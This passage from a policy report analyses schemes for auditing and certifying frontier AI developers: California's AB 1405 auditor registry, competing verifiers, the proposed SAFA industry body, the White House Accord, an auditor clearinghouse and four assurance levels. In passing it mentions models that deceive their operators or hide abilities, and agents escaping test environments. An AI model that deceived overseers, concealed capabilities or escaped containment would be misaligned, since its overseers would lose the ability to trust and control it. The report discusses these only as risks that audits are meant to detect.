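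CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules for auditors in general. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register with the same agency. Applicants must pay a fee, describe their business and explain their audit methods. They do not have to pass a competence test, but a registered auditor must assemble a team with the necessary skills. Auditors may not audit their own work, or assign staff who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and were responsible there for the subject of the audit. A draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit, but the final law bars only job talks during the audit.

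The auditor's report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not do. But the report goes to the audited company, which can keep it private.

Registered auditors must also print their registration number on their advertisements. The number may itself come to serve as a badge, and one that is easy to get. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, and observers could notice because the register is public. There is no similar public record of developers that fail an audit.

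Virginia also passed a measure on IVOs. Its title in Steptoe (2026), a law firm's list of state AI laws, refers to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The commission studies policy for the legislature, so the measure probably orders a study rather than creating a scheme.

### Whether competing verifiers would stay strict

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that IVOs would separate political questions from technical ones. An elected government would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would check whether a model stays within that limit. He says this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* also argues that a marketplace can reward verifiers for rigour and for improving their methods. Fathom wants verifiers in place before a crisis forces governments to improvise. That part of the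 case is persuasive. UL could write a hoverboard standard within months only because it already had engineers and laboratories.

Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts the other two arguments. He points out that evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept them out of politics. He also thinks competition would discourage IVOs from doing more than the government's minimum. Developers choose and pay their IVO and want a quick, cheap verdict, so an IVO that did more would lose business.

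Scholl expects buyers to do little to keep verifiers strict. A building's buyer wants a strict fire code because a fire would burn their own property. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The premium in the club model is therefore missing, and Scholl thinks it could even be negative, because customers may take light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

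He also doubts that penalties for bad verifiers would come soon enough or be severe enough. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 fine. Governments hesitate to shut down a large accounting firm because so few would be left, and rating agencies profited for years before the 2008 crisis exposed them. As a rough illustration of the effect of delay, suppose an IVO's licence is worth $100 million and the government would withdraw it ten years after a lenient verdict. With the club model's discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth about $35 million today. If the chance of discovery is only one in four, the expected loss falls to about $9 million, and a single large client might be worth more.

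Scholl finds enforcement weaker in Fathom's version than in Hadfield and Clark's. Hadfield and Clark's private regulator can impose meaningful penalties on a developer and keep it as a client, whereas an IVO's only serious sanction is to withdraw the certificate, which also ends its income from that developer.

Supporters of IVOs can reply that not every AI failure takes a decade to surface. The Hugging Face break-in became public within days, so a verifier that had just approved OpenAI's test environment would have faced questions almost at once. That reply works for frequent, visible failures but not for a rare catastrophe, which is what many people most want a verifier to prevent.

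Another option is to assign verifiers to developers at random. Scholl thinks this would remove the conflict of interest but end the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. The Gujarat experiment suggests that verifiers could compete for accuracy bonuses instead of clients. Someone would have to check their accuracy, which is easy when they measure smoke but hard when they judge that a model won't deceive its operators.

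Competition among certifiers has also done less damage where every laboratory applies the same written test, as UL and its rivals do. Tests for frontier models are still changing. The main attraction of Fathom's design is that each IVO can choose its own methods, but this freedom also makes a lenient IVO hard to spot.

Scholl concludes that competing verifiers would never be a sensible approach if the main goal is safety. This goes further than his examples support. In each one the client chose the auditor, so they are strong evidence against letting developers choose their verifier but weaker evidence against having several verifiers.

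### The body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Nearly everything public about the AI industry's plan for a standards body comes from one news site, The Information, and its unnamed sources. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

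Later articles repeat that report. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that her site had not verified it. 李 (2026) retold it more fully on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The coverage therefore relies on one set of anonymous sources, plus OpenAI's confirmation that talks took place. There is no confirmed report that the body has launched.

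The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, it would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. In this report's terms, it would be a scheme owner and an accreditor. The planners have not decided whether it should also run tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some planners think the Center lacks the resources to keep up.

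The model for SAFA is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, fines them and publishes its disciplinary actions. It is effective largely because of two things SAFA would lack. American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels loses its business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must also approve FINRA's rules and can discipline it. An AI developer that SAFA expelled could carry on as before unless its customers or insurers objected.

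The companies originally wanted federal oversight. 李 says that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

SAFA's membership rules are not settled. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, will probably be outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might apply to them if their models became capable enough. The three founders took the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's index, so SAFA would start as TRUSTe did, with the most reputable members available. Outsiders could therefore learn little from its early record about how it would treat a careless applicant.

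Some critics worry more about the companies the plan might exclude. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has compared it to a cartel, The Straits Times reported. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety standards, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The industry association in the club model supports his suspicion. But competition law also makes strictness harder, because without an exemption, rivals who jointly punish a member risk a lawsuit. A scheme might therefore be safest legally if it admitted everyone and expelled nobody.

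Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects the industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times. The largest developers would then fund the body that certifies their auditors, which would repeat the applicant-pays problem one level up. Beth Barnes is among the people being discussed for scientific adviser, and SAFA might have to certify METR, the organisation she heads. The planners had not yet contacted some of the people on the list of possible leaders. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

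Elon Musk has suggested a different kind of self-regulation, in which competing developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, as INPO's visiting operators do. They would also have a motive to exaggerate faults and copy good ideas, which INPO's members, as regional electricity monopolies, did not.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and said he would name someone to oversee it.

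The Accord includes Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which are not among SAFA's three planners, and public reports describe few requirements. No common test or standard for the auditors has emerged. Without one, a signatory could probably meet its promise to use an outside auditor with the kind of management-system audit that several signatories already undergo. All six could then cite an audit, which would not help customers tell which of them is more careful.

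### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In a Federation of American Scientists memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks, collect a fee from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each. This would prevent developers from seeking out a lenient auditor and keep auditors from depending on any one developer for their next job.

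The clearinghouse would be close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, except that a developer that expected a bad verdict could stay out. It could still be useful. If most developers joined, staying out would be a warning sign, and those that joined would have accepted an auditor they did not choose, which a careless developer might be reluctant to do. It would be hard to persuade the first few developers to risk a bad verdict when their competitors had not.

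Garcia and Siegel Singh write that safety claims about AI "rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies select. This is a slight exaggeration, since Gray Swan and other outsiders test released models without asking permission, but it is close to true for anything that requires inside access.

They also explain why they want a government body to oversee private auditors rather than do the testing itself. Recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence, so an agency's technical verdict on a model might change with the president. A federal clearinghouse could have the same weakness, however, because a president who favored a particular developer could pressure whoever assigns the auditors, which would be less visible than changing a published verdict. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that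 would need government approval for its standards but could revoke an auditor's accreditation itself. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

### Compulsory audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Steptoe listed as enacted by August 2026, makes audits mandatory for the developers it covers. On 10 November, Australia's government announced plans for a law that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, with a regulator and "significant penalties" for breaches, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies it would cover.

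When certification is mandatory, careless developers can't stay out, and a lax scheme can't attract more of them than a strict one. But a certificate that every covered company must hold, like INPO membership, doesn't distinguish good companies from bad, so outsiders need to see the findings to tell them apart. Mandatory certification also doesn't make auditors honest, as Gujarat's old arrangement showed.

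A law can also apply to too few cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to cover too little to change how employers behave. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers could largely decide whether the law covered their software, so a missing audit could mean that an employer had broken the law or that it was exempt. A law on frontier AI would have the same weakness if it let developers judge which of their models are dangerous enough to be covered.

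The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most serious ways AI causes harm, or protect AI companies more than the public. California's abandoned presumption of reasonable care shows how the second could happen, since an injured person would have had to overcome the certificate in court despite having no say in how the certifier earned its fee. The centre's companion review, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), describes a more basic problem. Researchers still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to, and they disagree about which risks matter most, so even an honest auditor with full access could certify the wrong thing.

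### Four levels of assurance

Because audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels below come from the paper. The examples are invented and show how an auditor might check a developer's claim that the agents it is testing cannot reach the internet.

- **AAL-1.** The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. It might read the design of the test environment and try to break out of a copy. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
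- **AAL-2.** The auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole. It might read the network logs, interview engineers and ask who has permission to switch a filter off. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3.** The auditor takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It might collect the logs itself and trace every place where the company runs the model internally.
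- **AAL-4.** The auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result. It would have to establish, for instance, that there was no second test environment that nobody had mentioned.

The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible and asks developers and donors to pay for research and trials. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so their employers could benefit if the proposal succeeds.

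An AAL-2 audit would have been more likely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to find the weaknesses behind the July incidents, because AAL-2 is supposed to cover internal use and not just whether procedures exist. An AAL-2 audit might still have missed them, as the company's own engineers did.

The levels describe how thorough the audit was, not how safe the developer is. A company with an AAL-1 audit and no serious findings may be less safe than one with an AAL-2 audit and three serious findings, because the second auditor looked harder. But "AAL-2 audited" would look impressive on a website whatever the auditor had found. Developers also have a reason to stop at the lowest level their customers accept, since a deeper audit costs more and is more likely to produce an embarrassing report. Any mark based on the levels would need to show both the level and the verdict, and it would need an expiry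 rule. The paper recommends that a finding lapse automatically once one of its main assumptions stops being true, for example because the company has changed the model.

### Whether grades let a scheme admit many and demand much

A scheme with several grades can set a low bar for entry and a high one for its top grade, while a scheme with one badge can set only one bar. In the invented example at the start of this report, the large, loose scheme's single badge meant a 69% chance that a developer was sound. Suppose that scheme instead gave a gold badge to the 21 developers that the small, strict scheme would have accepted, and a silver badge to the rest. Of the 21 developers with gold badges, 20 would be sound.

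| Badge | Developers | Sound ones | Chance that a holder is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 21 | 20 | 95% |
| Silver | 59 | 35 | 59% |
| None | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The scheme still has 80 members, and gold is as reliable as the small scheme's mark. But a silver holder is now slightly less likely to be sound than a developer picked at random, who has a 60% chance. The 59 companies with silver badges were better off when one badge covered everybody, so they would probably oppose the change, and they outnumber the gold holders almost three to one. A scheme owner that depends on members' fees has to take their opposition seriously. Grades are also easier to introduce at the start than to add later.

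LEED, the American rating for green buildings, has used grades for over two decades. Under its 2009 edition, a building could earn up to 110 points for measures such as saving water, using recycled materials or providing bicycle storage. Forty points earned a Certified rating, 50 Silver, 60 Gold and 80 Platinum. Builders decide how many points to pursue, usually at the design stage.

*Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) found that buildings' LEED scores cluster at and just above the certification thresholds. If builders cared only about the building itself, scores would be spread fairly smoothly. A project heading for 57 points has good reason to find three more to reach the threshold at 60, but then has little reason to look for a 61st. The grades therefore seem to encourage extra effort below each threshold and discourage it above. Builders also tend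 to choose the cheapest remaining points, and a point for bicycle storage counts as much as a point for saving energy.

A grade may also be a poor guide to results. *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?* (Newsham et al., 2009) examined energy use in 100 certified buildings. On average, the buildings used 18 to 39% less energy per square metre than conventional ones, though more than a quarter used more. Measured energy use hardly varied with the level of certification. LEED awards points for many things besides energy, so a Gold rating can still be meaningful, but a tenant had no good reason to expect lower heating bills in a Gold building than in a Silver one.

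LEED shows that a scheme can grow large and keep a demanding top grade, since a Platinum building still has to earn 80 points however many Certified ones there are. But it doesn't show that a higher grade means better results, or that members will go beyond the next threshold. Those weaknesses might matter more for AI. If a safety grade required a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests in a known test, developers would have a reason to train their models only until they reached that score. It would help to change the test questions between assessments, to grade models on their behavior and not on their developers' documents, and to set separate minimums for each kind of risk, like B Corp's new ones.

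Two grades are probably also enough, because each extra grade brings a scheme closer to exact scores, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue discourage middling companies from seeking certification.

### Money, staff and access for evaluators

All these designs depend on people who can test frontier models, and few people can. METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no payment from AI companies, including OpenAI, for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An unfavorable evaluation of OpenAI therefore wouldn't lose it a fee, but OpenAI could still give it less access next time. METR's reliance on donations also limits how fast it can grow.

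AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes audits and helps set standards but doesn't carry out audits itself. It has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried". Some of them may hold shares in the companies AVERI wants audited. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would pay approved assessors. The fund would avoid some of the competition-law problems that arise when rivals share costs.

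Rules that make evaluators more independent also shrink the number available. Much of the expertise in testing frontier models comes from people who have worked at the companies that build them. Brundage, Barnes and Paul Christiano, another possible adviser to SAFA, all used to work at OpenAI. AB 1405's 12-month rule sensibly keeps recent employees from auditing their own former work, but a verifier with five specialists might have to leave two of them off an audit. Brundage and colleagues want both cooling-off periods in both directions and rapid growth in the number of auditors. These goals are reasonable, but it will be hard to achieve them at the same time.

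Accountants may fill some of the gap. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting many of its requirements if they follow their own profession's rules. Accounting firms have thousands of staff and long experience of checking records, but presumably few people who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability. If these firms take most of the market, paperwork audits could become common even though models are still rarely tested.

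Auditors are also limited by access. Independent auditors can typically use only a model's public interface, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The EU's code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access for testing, Fortune (2026) reported. That helps evaluators test the model but does not by itself give them access to the company's logs, staff or security systems.

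Amodei's September essay went further and proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to verify developers' safety measures. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. An evaluator inside the company could see a filter fail on the day it fails. Unlike government inspectors at nuclear plants, though, the evaluator would be there at the developer's invitation, and the terms of that invitation will matter, including whether the evaluator may publish its findings without permission.
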